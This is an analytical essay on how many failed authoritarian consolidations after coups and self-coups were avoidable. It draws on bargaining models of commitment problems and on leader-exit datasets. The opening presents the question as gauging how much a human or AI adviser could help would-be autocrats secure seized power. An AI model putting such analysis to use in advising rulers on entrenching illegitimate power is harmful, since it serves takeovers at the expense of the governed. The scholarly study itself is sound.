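# How many failed authoritarian consolidations could better strategy have prevented?

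## What the question asks and what would count as an avoidable failure

Authoritarian consolidation is when a person or group that has recently taken power secures its hold on the state. It often fails. Officers who seized power in a coup lose it to another coup, or a president who discarded the constitution goes into exile before his new powers are secure. Political scientists have counted such failures for decades and disagree about their causes, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many the ruler could have avoided with better strategy.

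Such an estimate would help show how much a would-be autocrat could gain from good advice. If most new rulers fall because of their own mistakes, a human adviser or AI system that catches those mistakes in time could help them a great deal. Advice would help little if most fall because trusting them is too risky for those around them, since a ruler can do everything right and his allies may still not believe him. The estimate also matters to people who want takeovers to fail.

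### Which falls to count

A *failed consolidation* is the removal of a person or group that has recently taken power, before their rule is secure and within a stated number of years, called the *observation window*. This definition excludes the many failed coups, because plotters who never reach office have nothing to consolidate. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses the Cline Center's record of coups in roughly 130 countries between 1950 and 2021, and reports 463 country-years with a failed coup and 376 with a successful one. The 376 is only a rough count of the takeovers by coup available to study, because a country can have more than one coup in a year.

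A longer window can only add failures to the count. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018), a study of how dictators enter and leave office, mentions Isabel Perón of Argentina, who succeeded her husband as president and lost office less than two years later. Her fall would count as a failure under a three-year window but not a one-year one. General Ibrahim Abboud, who took power in Sudan in 1958 and lost it in 1964, would not count even under a five-year window.

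The window can also change the proportion of falls that were avoidable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 new rulers 15 fall in the first year, 15 in the second or third, and 10 in the fourth or fifth, and that better choices would have permanently saved 9, 6 and 2 of them respectively. Widening the window from one year to three to five then raises the number of failures from 15 to 30 to 40, but lowers the avoidable proportion from 60 per cent to 50 to 42.5. If better choices would only have delayed a ruler's fall from year two to year four, that failure counts as avoidable with a three-year window but not with a five-year one.

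Real data rarely allow this comparison, because many datasets leave out the quickest failures. An early dataset by the political scientist Barbara Geddes covers only authoritarian regimes that lasted three years or more and treats shorter episodes as interregna, so anyone who applied a three-year window to it would find almost no failures. Sudduth and Bell set their minimum at one week in power. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis on coups and their aftermath, sets it at 180 days, arguing that very short-lived leaders never consolidate authority and would distort the comparison of tenures. That is defensible in a study of tenure, but in a count of failed consolidations it excludes some of the clearest cases.

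In Zhu's data, 154 leaders came to office through a coup and lasted the 180 days, and 61 of them were still in office and under observation after five years. Some of the other 93 died in office or left by regular means, and for others the data may end, so they can't all be counted as failed consolidations. Zhu counts 75 of the 152 coup-installed leaders in the statistical model as ousted at some point in their tenure, by coup, assassination or resignation under pressure. So at most about half of those who got through the first six months lost power involuntarily within five years.

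The answer also depends on who counts as having taken power. An elected president who overstays his term has in a sense seized power, even though he already held the office. Zhu calls this an autocoup and counts the leader's time in power from the day the lawful term would have ended, which for Vladimir Putin means 2008. Of the 58 autocoup leaders in the model, 20 were ousted, so adding them to the coup leaders lowers the overall proportion ousted from 49 per cent to 45. Which cases count as autocoups is also unsettled. An earlier draft of the chapter, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, had 86 successful autocoups between 1945 and 2020, while the finished thesis has 64 over a period three years longer.

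Even counts of coups differ, though coups sound easier to count. For 1950 to 2016, Sudduth and Bell list 95 rulers who entered by a reshuffling coup, which changes the leader and keeps the regime, and 108 who entered by a regime-changing coup, which replaces both. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) counts 147 dictators who entered by regime-changing coup from 1946 to 2020. At Sudduth and Bell's average rate, the eight extra years would account for only about 13 of the 39 additional rulers. Different definitions presumably explain most of the rest.

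The number of failures also depends on whether we count individuals or groups. Goldring and Matthews describe the Iraqi coup of July 1968, led by Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Salih Ammash and Hardan al-Tikriti. Al-Bakr became president and pushed out the other two within a few years. Nobody failed if we count heads of state, but two of the three did if we count junta members. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) show that a dictator's exit may bring in democracy, a rival autocracy, or another member of the same ruling group, so researchers who treat every change of leader as a change of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent.

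### Mistakes, commitment failures and bad luck

The simplest reason for a ruler's fall is a mistake. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020), a study of how autocracies gave way to democracy, defines a mistake as choosing an option with a lower expected payoff than another feasible one. An option is *feasible* if the ruler could have taken it at the time, given his resources, allies and circumstances. A junta with an empty treasury cannot double the army's pay, so failing to do so is not a mistake, even if the raise would have helped.

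A commitment failure is a breakdown caused by a promise that both sides want kept but nobody can believe, because the person making it will later gain by breaking it. Svolik (2012) argues that dictators have to manage two conflicts, one with the masses they rule and one with the elites they rule alongside, and promises can fail in either. The Iraqi case is an example of the second conflict. Goldring and Matthews explain that a fellow plotter's readiness to overthrow a ruler makes him valuable before a coup and a threat afterwards. The new president can swear that his comrades' posts are safe, but they know he stands to gain by removing them later, and he knows that they know this.

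A failure counts as bad luck if the ruler chose as well as he could and lost anyway. Treisman points out that a gamble can be the best choice available and still fail, and that a ruler with only poor options makes no mistake by taking the least poor one. Pure examples are hard to find. In the magazine Asterisk, Treisman offers the case of Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, the fraudulently elected president of Ecuador whom strikes and protests forced out during the Depression. Treisman says it is hard to think of a step that would have saved him, but later in the same article he writes that Martínez fell because he tried to assume dictatorial powers, which sounds like something he could have avoided.

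A single fall can have all of these causes. For example, a ruler might fail to convince his deputy that the deputy's post is safe, so the deputy begins to plot. The ruler receives a report of the plot but misreads it, and on the night of the coup a flooded road delays the regiment that would have rescued him. He would have survived if the distrust, the misreading or the flood had been absent. A historian sorting falls by cause would have to count this one under commitment failures, mistakes and bad luck, so the shares for the three causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. A commitment failure also doesn't show that a fall was unavoidable, since this ruler could have survived by reading the report correctly.

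### The best choice, given what knowledge?

The *avoidable share* is the proportion of failed consolidations that would not have failed within the observation window if the ruler had chosen the best feasible options. This definition leaves open how much the ruler is assumed to have known. His best choice could be judged against what he knew, what he could have found out, or full knowledge of the situation, and each standard is more demanding than the one before. Full knowledge covers the facts at the time, including other people's secrets, but not future events such as floods.

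An invented example shows how much the three standards differ. A general has ruled for eight months when the commander of the capital's garrison arrests him. The general could have stopped the coup if he had known of the plot. The rows below describe the same coup and differ only in the evidence that existed beforehand.

| Evidence of the plot before the coup | Best given what he knew | Best given what he could have found out | Best given full knowledge |
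|---|---|---|---|
| An aide reported it and he ignored the report | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Nobody reported it, but an inquiry would have revealed it | Not avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Nothing could have revealed it | Not avoidable | Not avoidable | Avoidable |

Treisman's definition of a mistake is at the strict end because it rests on objective probabilities. A ruler who reasons flawlessly from false beliefs has still made what Treisman calls a mistake of information. In a mistake of calculation, the beliefs are accurate but the reasoning is faulty. Under the loosest standard, only failures of reasoning count. Treisman says in Asterisk that some rulers fell to coups they could have prevented with "a little advance warning". Whether those falls were avoidable in practice depends on whether the rulers could have gotten such a warning.

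The middle standard is the relevant one for judging an adviser's worth. A good adviser can go beyond what the ruler already believes by comparing reports, asking what is missing from them and saying which inquiries are worth making, but he cannot pass on what nobody could have discovered. The inquiry must have been feasible and must have looked worthwhile beforehand. There may have been forty commanders to investigate and only enough people to investigate five, and everyone knows which commander mattered only after the arrest. The middle standard is also the hardest to apply, because the historian has to judge what an inquiry that never took place would have found.

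### A mistake that contributed and a mistake that decided

A ruler who made a mistake and then fell might have fallen anyway. A *contributing mistake* is one that made his removal more likely, whether or not he would have been removed without it. A *decisive mistake* is one without which he would have stayed in power through the end of the window.

Treisman writes in Asterisk that a ruler generally makes a mistake by choosing an action that gives the regime a 10 per cent chance of survival when another would give it 20 per cent. Extending this example shows how far the share of failures involving a mistake may exceed the share that were avoidable. If 100 rulers in that position all chose the worse action, 90 would fall, compared with 80 if they all chose the better one. All 90 would have made a contributing mistake, but only 10 of them, about 11 per cent, would have survived without it, assuming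 that no ruler who survived on the worse action would have fallen on the better one. If the better action had instead offered a 90 per cent chance, 80 of the 90 falls, or 89 per cent, would have been avoidable. A historian who recorded only that each fallen ruler made a mistake would report 100 per cent in both cases, and even one who knew the odds could not say which rulers the better action would have saved.

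Treisman follows the philosopher J. L. Mackie in defining what it means for a mistake to cause a change of regime. The mistake was a necessary part of a combination of circumstances that was sufficient for the change, though a different combination might also have been sufficient. Without the mistake, the ruler might still have fallen by another route, perhaps a few months later. The proportion of falls with a contributing mistake is therefore at best an upper limit on the avoidable share, and only if the historian has missed no mistakes and has judged them by the same standard of knowledge.

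### Where evidence could come from

All the evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun a ruler's fall with a better strategy. Formal models of power-sharing can show that a ruler may fall even when he makes the best choice at every step, but not how often this happens. Datasets of leaders' exits record how many rulers fell and how (by coup, protest, rebellion or assassination), but contain little about the options they passed over. Researchers have to look for those in histories, as Treisman did on a large scale for transitions to democracy, which overlap with failed consolidations but are not the same. Anyone reading a history knows how it ended, so hindsight can distort their judgment of a ruler's choices. Comparing fallen rulers with survivors offers some protection against this, because a mistake that survivors made just as often is a poor explanation of why the others fell. Counterfactual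 studies of single cases examine most closely what a ruler could have known and done, but they cover very few rulers.

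## Theory: when a ruler falls even though he makes no mistake

Much of the theory of commitment failure comes from the study of war. War is destructive, so two states that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal. The first is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. The second is that the two sides may agree on all the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

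A coup can split the army and get people on both sides killed, so there should be some division of money and offices that a ruler and a discontented general both prefer to a fight. Formal models show how they can fail to agree on one even when neither makes a mistake.

### The commitment problem

Fearon's main example is preventive war, where one state is growing stronger while its rival declines. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, because a believable promise would prevent an attack now. But nobody can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger, it can demand more and the rival will have to give way. So the declining state attacks while its chances are still good. According to Fearon, it acts out of fear of the peace it would have to accept later, and may do so even if it never expects to be attacked. The war happens even though both sides know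 the odds and understand each other's motives.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this happens. In his general setting two parties divide a stream of benefits over time, and either can use force (a coup is one of his examples) to secure an expected share of it. Force destroys some of the benefits, and the balance of strength changes from one period to the next. Call the party that is weak now but growing stronger party 1, and its opponent party 2. Bargaining breaks down when

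δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what each party can expect to secure by force, B is the total value of present and future benefits, and δ is the weight the parties give to the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party has received as much as it could get by force.

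The condition comes from a limit on what party 1 can offer. It can hand over everything available today and promise future payments, but it can't credibly promise to accept less than it could take by force once it is strong. If the most party 1 can credibly offer is worth less to party 2 than fighting now, party 2 fights.

### A ruler who cannot offer enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four periods remain and each is worth 10 to whoever rules. A general can strike now with a 0.5 chance of winning all 40, but he loses 4 by striking, whether or not he wins. Striking is worth 0.5 × 40 − 4 = 16. Next period the ruler will have a new palace guard, and the general's chance will fall to 0.1. With three periods left, a strike would then be worth 0.1 × 30 − 4 = −1. The general would not attempt it, and the ruler would have no reason to pay him anything.

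The general will therefore keep the peace for 16, but the ruler has only this period's 10 to give him. The ruler would rather pay the other 6 later than fight, because paying would leave him with 24, while a fight gives him an even chance of 40, which is worth 20. But the general knows that the later payments will never come, so he strikes, and the ruler falls half the time however well he plays.

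Powell's condition gives the same result. The ruler can count on only 20 now but on 30 if he reaches the next period, because the general will then have no credible threat, so the shift in power is 10. The surplus is 40 less the ruler's 20 and the general's 16, or 4. The shift exceeds the surplus by 6, the same amount by which the ruler's best offer falls short.

A slower shift would have kept the peace. If the general's chance fell only to one in three, a strike next period would still be worth 6, so the ruler would have to keep paying him. The general could then expect 10 now and 6 later, as much as he would get by striking.

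An arrangement that guarantees the general 2 in each of the three later periods, perhaps through a post that the ruler cannot take away, would raise the offer to 16 and make peace possible. At exactly 16 the general is indifferent, but the ruler could offer a little more and still do better than by fighting.

If 100 rulers were in this position without such an arrangement, about 50 would fall. All of those falls would be avoidable if the rulers could have set up the arrangement but overlooked it, and none would be if nobody could have set it up. The coups would look identical in both cases. A fall is "structural" only if none of the ruler's feasible options would have prevented it, so a historian has to know what those options were before using the word.

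Fearon mentions another option, which may or may not be feasible. A state that is growing stronger can have reason to give away some of its new strength. He reads the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. The ruler in the example might likewise put off creating his palace guard. But a concession can make the problem worse if it strengthens whoever receives it. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. A general who was given control of the capital's arsenal might also use it to demand more.

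### A ruler who does not know how much to offer

Private information can also bring down a ruler who chooses well. According to Powell, a larger offer is more likely to secure peace but leaves less for the person who makes it, so the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal.

Suppose the general can now trust the ruler's promises, but the ruler doesn't know how strong the general is. There is a one-in-four chance that the general is strong, meaning he would win with probability 0.5, which makes a strike worth 16 to him. Otherwise he is weak and would win with probability 0.2, which makes a strike worth only 4. Offering 16 satisfies either kind of general and leaves the ruler 24. If the ruler offers 4, a weak general accepts and leaves him 36, while a strong one strikes and leaves him an even chance of 40, for an overall average of 32. The ruler should therefore offer 4, even though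 this gives him a one-in-eight chance of falling.

If he does fall, he could not have avoided it given what he knew, but with full knowledge he would have offered 16 and survived. Whether the smaller offer was a mistake also depends on what the ruler wants. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, analyses dictators' decisions as attempts to maximise the regime's chances of survival. A ruler who cared only about survival would have been mistaken not to offer 16 from the start.

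### Rulers and the people who put them in power

Political scientists and economists have built more detailed models of a ruler and his allies. In each model the ruler can lose power in equilibrium, meaning he falls even though nobody involved could have done better by changing only his own choices.

Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), considers a dictator who can use his position to take power from his allies. The allies try to deter him by threatening a coup. If they could see everything he did, they might never have to carry out the threat. But they usually see only hints of a power grab, and if they waited for proof, a careful dictator could take their power with little risk. So they sometimes act on suspicion, and can overthrow a dictator who has taken no power from them.

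Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which allies can still threaten the ruler, from established ones, in which he has become too powerful for them to do so. The theory is meant to explain why some dictators last for decades and others only briefly. It also implies that the danger from allies drops sharply once a ruler survives the contested period, so most failed consolidations should occur during that period. Researchers can test this by counting how often insiders remove rulers, but the removal rate would also fall with time in office if incompetent rulers fell first.

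*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a problem that starts before the leader takes power, when he chooses how many captains to recruit and how much to promise them. Challengers appear at random times. The probability that a leader with *n* captains beats a rival with *m* is nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ), where *s* measures how much an advantage in numbers matters. The captains fight first and receive most of their reward afterwards, when the leader may no longer need them.

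Myerson's numerical example shows how much a leader could gain by cheating his captains. Rule yields an income of 90 per unit of time, and in equilibrium each contender has 30 captains and pays them 2.5 each, which totals 83 per cent of the income. For a leader who has just won, keeping his word has a present value of 100. Paying nobody has a present value of 360, because he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him in the first place.

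Myerson's answer is a court where the captains meet regularly and would notice if the leader cheated any of them. If they can also depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating and his promises become credible, so a leader does better when his own supporters can remove him.

Even a leader with such a court often loses. Every contender chooses the same optimal size of force, so each side has an even chance of winning a battle. In the example, challenges arrive at a rate of 0.2, or one every five years on average if the unit of time is a year. At that rate, 26 per cent of rulers would fall within three years and 39 per cent within five, even if nobody made a mistake. These percentages depend entirely on Myerson's illustrative numbers and are not estimates for real rulers. But they do show that a high rate of failure is not, by itself, evidence of bad strategy.

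A ruler in this model can also lose support because his supporters expect each other to leave. Nobody wants to fight for a leader who will have too few supporters. In the example, captains would not fight for a leader with fewer than about six of them, even if he promised them the entire income.

The model implies that successful new rulers should have a council or court where their main supporters can share what they know, and that tyrants who abuse their own courtiers should be rare. Myerson treats Ivan the Terrible and Stalin as exceptions, possible only because early supporters misjudged them. But people who help with a coup may misjudge its leader quite often, so such exceptions may not be rare among new rulers.

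In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (working paper 2006, journal version 2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study which coalitions can last when members can't make binding promises. Any group that holds most of the power in a coalition can expel the rest, so each member has to choose whom to side with. Two-person coalitions almost never last, because the stronger partner can remove the weaker one.

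A coalition of three can be more stable. Suppose three officers have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be exposed to expulsion by the stronger, so he refuses to take part. Now suppose a fourth officer with a strength of 10 rules alongside them. The other three have 12 of the total strength of 22, which is enough to expel him, and their coalition would be stable afterwards. His strength also prevents him from saving himself through a pact with one or two of them, because he would be stronger than his partners combined and could expel them later, whatever he had promised.

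The paper predicts that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, and it gives conditions under which the most powerful people end up outside the ruling coalition. The Iraqi junta of 1968, in which al-Bakr got rid of both his fellow plotters, fits the theory only if either al-Bakr had become stronger than the other two combined or one of them failed to see that he would be next once the other had gone. In the second case, that plotter would have fallen because of a mistake.

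### Could the ruler have made his promises credible?

In the worked example, better strategy could have saved the ruler only if he was able to set up the guarantee. Researchers disagree about how much choice rulers have over such guarantees.

Some scholars treat institutions as strategic choices. Magaloni, in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a ruling party can make a dictator's promises credible if it really controls access to political posts and people expect it to last. The dictator has reason to uphold such a system because it reduces the danger he faces from conspiracies, coups and rebellions. Boix and Svolik (2009) also set out conditions under which dictatorships create parties, committees of notables and parliaments, and argue that these institutions make the regimes more stable. On this view, a ruler who could have created such institutions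 but didn't made a mistake, and his later fall may have been avoidable.

Others doubt that an institution can do much unless somebody has the power to enforce it. In the worked example, someone has to make the ruler pay the general in the later periods, when the general's chance of a successful strike has fallen to 0.1. If the general had friends strong enough to force the payment, his chance would probably not have fallen so far. The guarantee would then only reflect an existing balance of power, and a ruler facing a different balance could not have copied it.

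According to Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I*, Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert argue that a new leader is less likely to overturn power-sharing when an "old guard" of retired leaders and party elders can still oversee him. A ruler who has just taken power can't create an old guard if none exists.

Meng's *Accessing the State* takes a position between these two. Meng argues that institutions constrain autocrats only when they change the underlying distribution of power. Elites with high government posts gain resources and prestige, build up their own support, and in time become strong enough to enforce the ruler's promise, which also makes them strong enough to threaten him. But in Meng's model the ruler decides at the start whether to give elites that access, so the balance of power is partly his choice.

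The balance-of-power view seems more persuasive for rulers who fall within a few years than for dictatorships in general. Magaloni's party works only if people expect it to last, and Meng's ministers need time to build up support, so a general deciding whether to strike this month can rely on neither. Myerson's court is a partial exception, because people who have plotted a coup together already meet and already know who was promised what. Historians can often find out whether the new ruler kept that group together, and this is better evidence of his feasible options than whether a party existed on paper.

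### Signs of commitment failure in the historical record

The theory suggests some evidence that would favour commitment failure over error. None of it is decisive.

Timing is the most direct sign. If a general knows that the ruler will dismiss him on Friday and strikes on Thursday, he is behaving like the general in the worked example. The colleagues who arrested Beria, the Soviet security chief, in 1953 may have had a similar motive. But the ruler may have provoked the strike through a mistake, such as announcing the dismissal before he had enough loyal troops. The plotters may also have acted on a false rumour, in which case the problem was bad information. With hindsight, it is also easy to find an appointment or reform that was due shortly after almost any coup.

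Another sign that a ruler fell without making a mistake is that an opponent refused a generous offer. The general in the example turns down everything the ruler can offer because the ruler's later payments are worthless to him. A real general might refuse for other reasons, such as overestimating his chances. An offer that looks generous to a historian might also have been worth less than the general could expect from a coup. If the ruler could credibly have paid more, he made a mistake by offering too little.

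A lack of offers doesn't rule out a commitment problem either. Fearon suggests that before 1914 Russian leaders might have wished to commit to restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a deal, so there was no point in proposing it. In some of the clearest commitment failures, there may therefore be no offers for researchers to find.

Evidence that the plotters understood the odds would also count in favour of commitment failure. A rough test is to add up each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. These estimates add up to well over 1, so at least one side was wrong, and Fearon uses the war to illustrate the problem of private information. If a ruler's and the plotters' estimates added up to about 1, misjudged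 strength would be a poor explanation for the coup.

But few plotters write down such estimates beforehand, and those who publish memoirs already know the outcome. We also can't tell from a single coup whether its chance of success was 50 per cent or 90. Even if the plotters understood the odds perfectly, the ruler may not have, and he could have fallen because he didn't realise he needed to make an offer.

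If uncertainty alone causes fights, a fight should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other. In Powell's discussion of the 1930s, British leaders were at first unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went, and they moved towards war as they became confident that they could not satisfy him. A break between a ruler and an ally who had come to understand him well would fit the same pattern. Such a break is weak evidence in the case of new rulers, because people who have just carried out a coup together often knew each other well beforehand.

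Many cases will show signs of both problems. Fearon finds both in the crisis of 1914, when German leaders were readier to risk war because they feared Russia's growing strength, but also seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

A decision that looks like a blunder may not have been one. Egorov and Sonin discuss dictators who appoint loyalists to jobs that require competence, or restrict the press even though this makes their own bureaucracy work worse. If such a ruler falls after his incompetent defence minister mishandles a mutiny, the appointment may still have been reasonable, because a more capable minister might have led the mutiny himself.

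## Leader-exit datasets: what they record about how rulers fall

Political scientists have compiled several lists of the world's leaders and how each left office. These are good evidence of who removed a ruler and when, but much weaker evidence of whether he could have prevented his removal.

### How researchers classify a ruler's exit

Many researchers start from Archigos, a dataset that identifies the person who actually held power in each independent state since 1875, whatever their title. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza classify an exit as regular if it followed the country's rules and conventions, irregular if it broke them, and foreign-imposed if another state removed the leader directly. Natural deaths are a separate category. For irregular exits after 1918, they also record whether soldiers, protesters, rebels or a lone assassin removed the leader.

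Datasets can classify the same exit differently when foreign powers did not remove the leader directly. Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, fell in 1953 to a coup that foreign powers orchestrated but Iranians carried out. Goemans and colleagues count his exit as irregular, while Sudduth and Bell count it as a foreign overthrow.

A regular exit can also be a failure. If generals tell a president to resign and he follows the constitutional procedure, his exit may look like an ordinary retirement. Licht's *Regular Turnover Details*, a supplement to version 4.1 of Archigos, helps identify such cases by recording how each leader left and whether the successor was an heir or a challenger, along with information about political pressure.

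Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* covers only dictatorships and uses "coup" for any forced removal by regime insiders, whether or not soldiers took part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 therefore counts as a coup.

Other researchers list coups rather than leaders. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne include every open and illegal attempt since 1950 by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. Geddes, Wright and Frantz track ruling groups, so their data can separate coups that end a regime from those that only replace its leader. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* combines the two sources and lists 78 successful coups against autocrats between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 replaced only the leader and 38 changed the regime. Colpus, a newer dataset by Chin, Carter and Wright, makes the same distinction for coups since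 the Second World War.

Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, cover countries with more than 500,000 people. They also list forced exits that they don't regard as coups, such as rebel victories and coerced resignations. They are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots.

Zhu's thesis adds leaders who tried to extend their own rule. Of the 83 attempts, 37 involved changing the rules to permit re-election, and 26 of those succeeded. All three leaders who simply refused to accept an election result failed.

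The table gives the coverage of the main lists. The Archigos figures are Zhu's, for the edition that runs to 2015.

| Dataset | What it lists | Years | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archigos | Effective leaders of independent states | 1875–2015 | 3,409 |
| Svolik | Non-constitutional exits of dictators | 1946–2008 | 316 |
| Sudduth and Bell | Leaders of dictatorships | 1950–2016 | 773 |
| *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* | Successful coups against autocrats | 1970–2006 | 78 |
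| Zhu | Leaders' attempts to extend their own rule | 1945–2023 | 83 |

Of these, only Zhu's data reach the West African coups that began in 2020. Sudduth and Bell posted their replication data in 2023, but their study stops at 2016.

The recorded coups are also concentrated in a few countries. Bolivia and Burkina Faso account for ten of the 78 coups in *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, and according to Zhu, more than a third of all coups since 1950 took place in ten countries. Any estimate from these lists of the share of failures that better strategy could have prevented would therefore depend heavily on whether rulers in those few countries had good options.

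### Who removes rulers

Svolik could establish how 303 of his 316 leaders fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Insiders remain the largest threat even if we leave out leaders who lasted less than a year.

Svolik's figure of 68 per cent depends on who counts as an insider. Sudduth and Bell classify officers who overturn the whole regime as outsiders. They count 270 leaders who lost office against their will. Reshuffling coups, which leave the regime in place, removed 83 of them, and legal manoeuvres such as impeachment removed another 19, so insiders under this narrower definition account for only 38 per cent. Adding the 66 regime-changing coups raises the share to 62 per cent, close to Svolik's figure. People who work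 for the state therefore carry out most removals, but many of them don't belong to the ruling group.

This difference affects how we read the evidence for commitment failure. A junta member who overthrows the president may well have stopped believing the president's promises, but a captain from a neglected garrison may never have received any, so a broken bargain is a less obvious explanation for his coup.

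Goemans and colleagues find that only about a fifth of leaders whom domestic opponents removed irregularly escaped exile, prison and death in the following year, so most such rulers had good reason to want to stay in power. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions, but only about a third involved overt violence. When a mere threat brings a ruler down, historians may have little evidence of how strong his opponents were or what they would have accepted.

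These totals also include dictators however long they had ruled. Khrushchev had led the Soviet Union for about a decade when his colleagues removed him, so his fall is not evidence about failed consolidation. For new rulers, we need to know how the risk of being removed changes with time in office.

### Time in office and the route to power

In Zhu's data, 60 per cent of the coup-installed leaders had dropped out of observation after five years, not all of them by force. Of the 61 who remained, 48 per cent dropped out in the next five years, and of the 32 left after that, 41 per cent dropped out in the following five. The danger seems greatest at the start, as Svolik's theory predicts, though the weakest rulers may simply have fallen first.

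Sudduth and Bell ask whether the way a leader took power predicts how he will lose it. Their model uses 3,613 leader-years (one for each year a leader spent in office). For each, it estimates the chances of staying in power and of five kinds of exit, taking account of national income, economic growth, war, regime type and the leader's age.

Leaders who replaced the whole regime, by rebellion, mass protest or regime-changing coup, were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who rose when the existing regime reorganised itself. Those reorganisations took place through a reshuffling coup or a forced choice of successor in a crisis.

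The difference is largest early on and lies mainly in the risk from outside the ruling group. In the first year, the model's coefficients imply that a leader who rose by reorganisation had about 13 times the odds of falling to a rebellion, mass protest or regime-changing coup. (The odds are the chance of such a fall divided by the chance of staying in office.) This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 37. By the fifth year the ratio is a little under 4, and after about eight years the difference is no longer statistically significant.

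Sudduth and Bell find no such advantage in the early years against a ruler's own allies, assassins or foreign powers. For leaders who had replaced the regime, the odds of removal by insiders fell by more than half between the first year and the fifth, while the odds of removal by outsiders nearly tripled. Insiders therefore account for more of the danger early on than later. Former rebels may be an exception, because they at first faced less danger from insiders than leaders who rose by reorganisation did. But only 31 leaders in the data came to power through rebellion or protest, so a few more cases could easily change this result.

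Sudduth and Bell's explanation is that overthrowing a regime proves to potential challengers that a leader has strong and loyal supporters. Those supporters may also protect him whatever challengers believe. Either way, part of a new ruler's risk depends on how strong he was when he took office. His fall may still be avoidable. A ruler with few supporters has less room for error, which could mean that he falls whatever he does, or that a single mistake determines whether he falls.

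Goemans and colleagues find that leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. But their data include democracies, where irregular entry and exit are both rare, so much of this pattern may reflect differences between countries.

Zhu's results may conflict less with Sudduth and Bell's than they first seem to. In the raw figures, leaders who extended their own rule lasted an average of 9.4 years after the extension, compared with 6.6 years for coup-installed leaders. An earlier draft, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, concludes that the route to power significantly affects how long a leader survives. But a leader who overstays his term has already survived it, while many of the weakest coup-makers are still in the comparison. The gap also comes mostly from the first five years, after which 68 per cent of the leaders who had extended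 their rule were still under observation, compared with 40 per cent of the coup-installed leaders. Over the next five years, the leaders who had extended their rule dropped out slightly faster.

Zhu then compares each group with leaders who took power by regular means. In a simple model that uses only conditions at the start of each leader's rule, coup-installed leaders have a hazard ratio of 1.77, meaning that their risk of removal at any given moment was 77 per cent higher. In a model that tracks economic growth and political violence over time, the ratio is 1.26 for coup-installed leaders and 1.22 for leaders who extended their rule, and neither differs significantly from 1. Regime type matters more, since leaders of military regimes faced about three times the risk of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

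This is weak evidence that the route to power makes no difference. Given the standard error, the risk for coup-installed leaders could be anywhere from slightly lower to about 75 per cent higher. A violent takeover can also cause the economic decline and unrest that the second model adjusts for, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect Zhu wants to measure. The 180-day minimum probably lowers the estimate for coup-installed leaders too, since Zhu expects that including the quickest falls would raise it.

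The two studies also have different research questions. Zhu puts all coup-installed leaders in one group and all forced exits in another, while Sudduth and Bell find that leaders who entered by different kinds of coup faced quite different dangers. Zhu's grouping could average out these differences.

### Why the manner of exit is not its cause

Three presidents could each be overthrown by their own colonels eight months after taking power, but for different reasons. The first publicly insulted the army, which was probably a mistake. The second faced a commitment problem, because he promised the colonels that they would keep their commands, but they knew he would be able to dismiss them once his new guard was ready. The third had a sensible plan to retire the colonels with generous pensions, but he was unlucky, because a clerk left the list of names where one of them could read it. All three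 exits would be in the same Archigos category, irregular removal by domestic military actors, so we can't tell from a count of coups how many rulers fell for each reason.

The fall of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic is a real example of this problem. On 20 September 1979, French paratroopers landed in the capital and restored former president David Dacko to power. Powell and Thyne list this as a coup, but Sudduth and Bell classify it as a foreign overthrow. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* also removes it from the list of coups, partly because the man who led the takeover had already broken with the regime.

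Neither label explains why France turned against a ruler it had supported for years. Earlier in 1979 Bokassa's forces had killed schoolchildren arrested after protests, and he was visiting Libya when the paratroopers landed. To judge whether his fall was avoidable, we would need to know whether restraint would have kept French support, whether he could have learned of the operation, and whether staying at home would have helped, but neither dataset records any of this.

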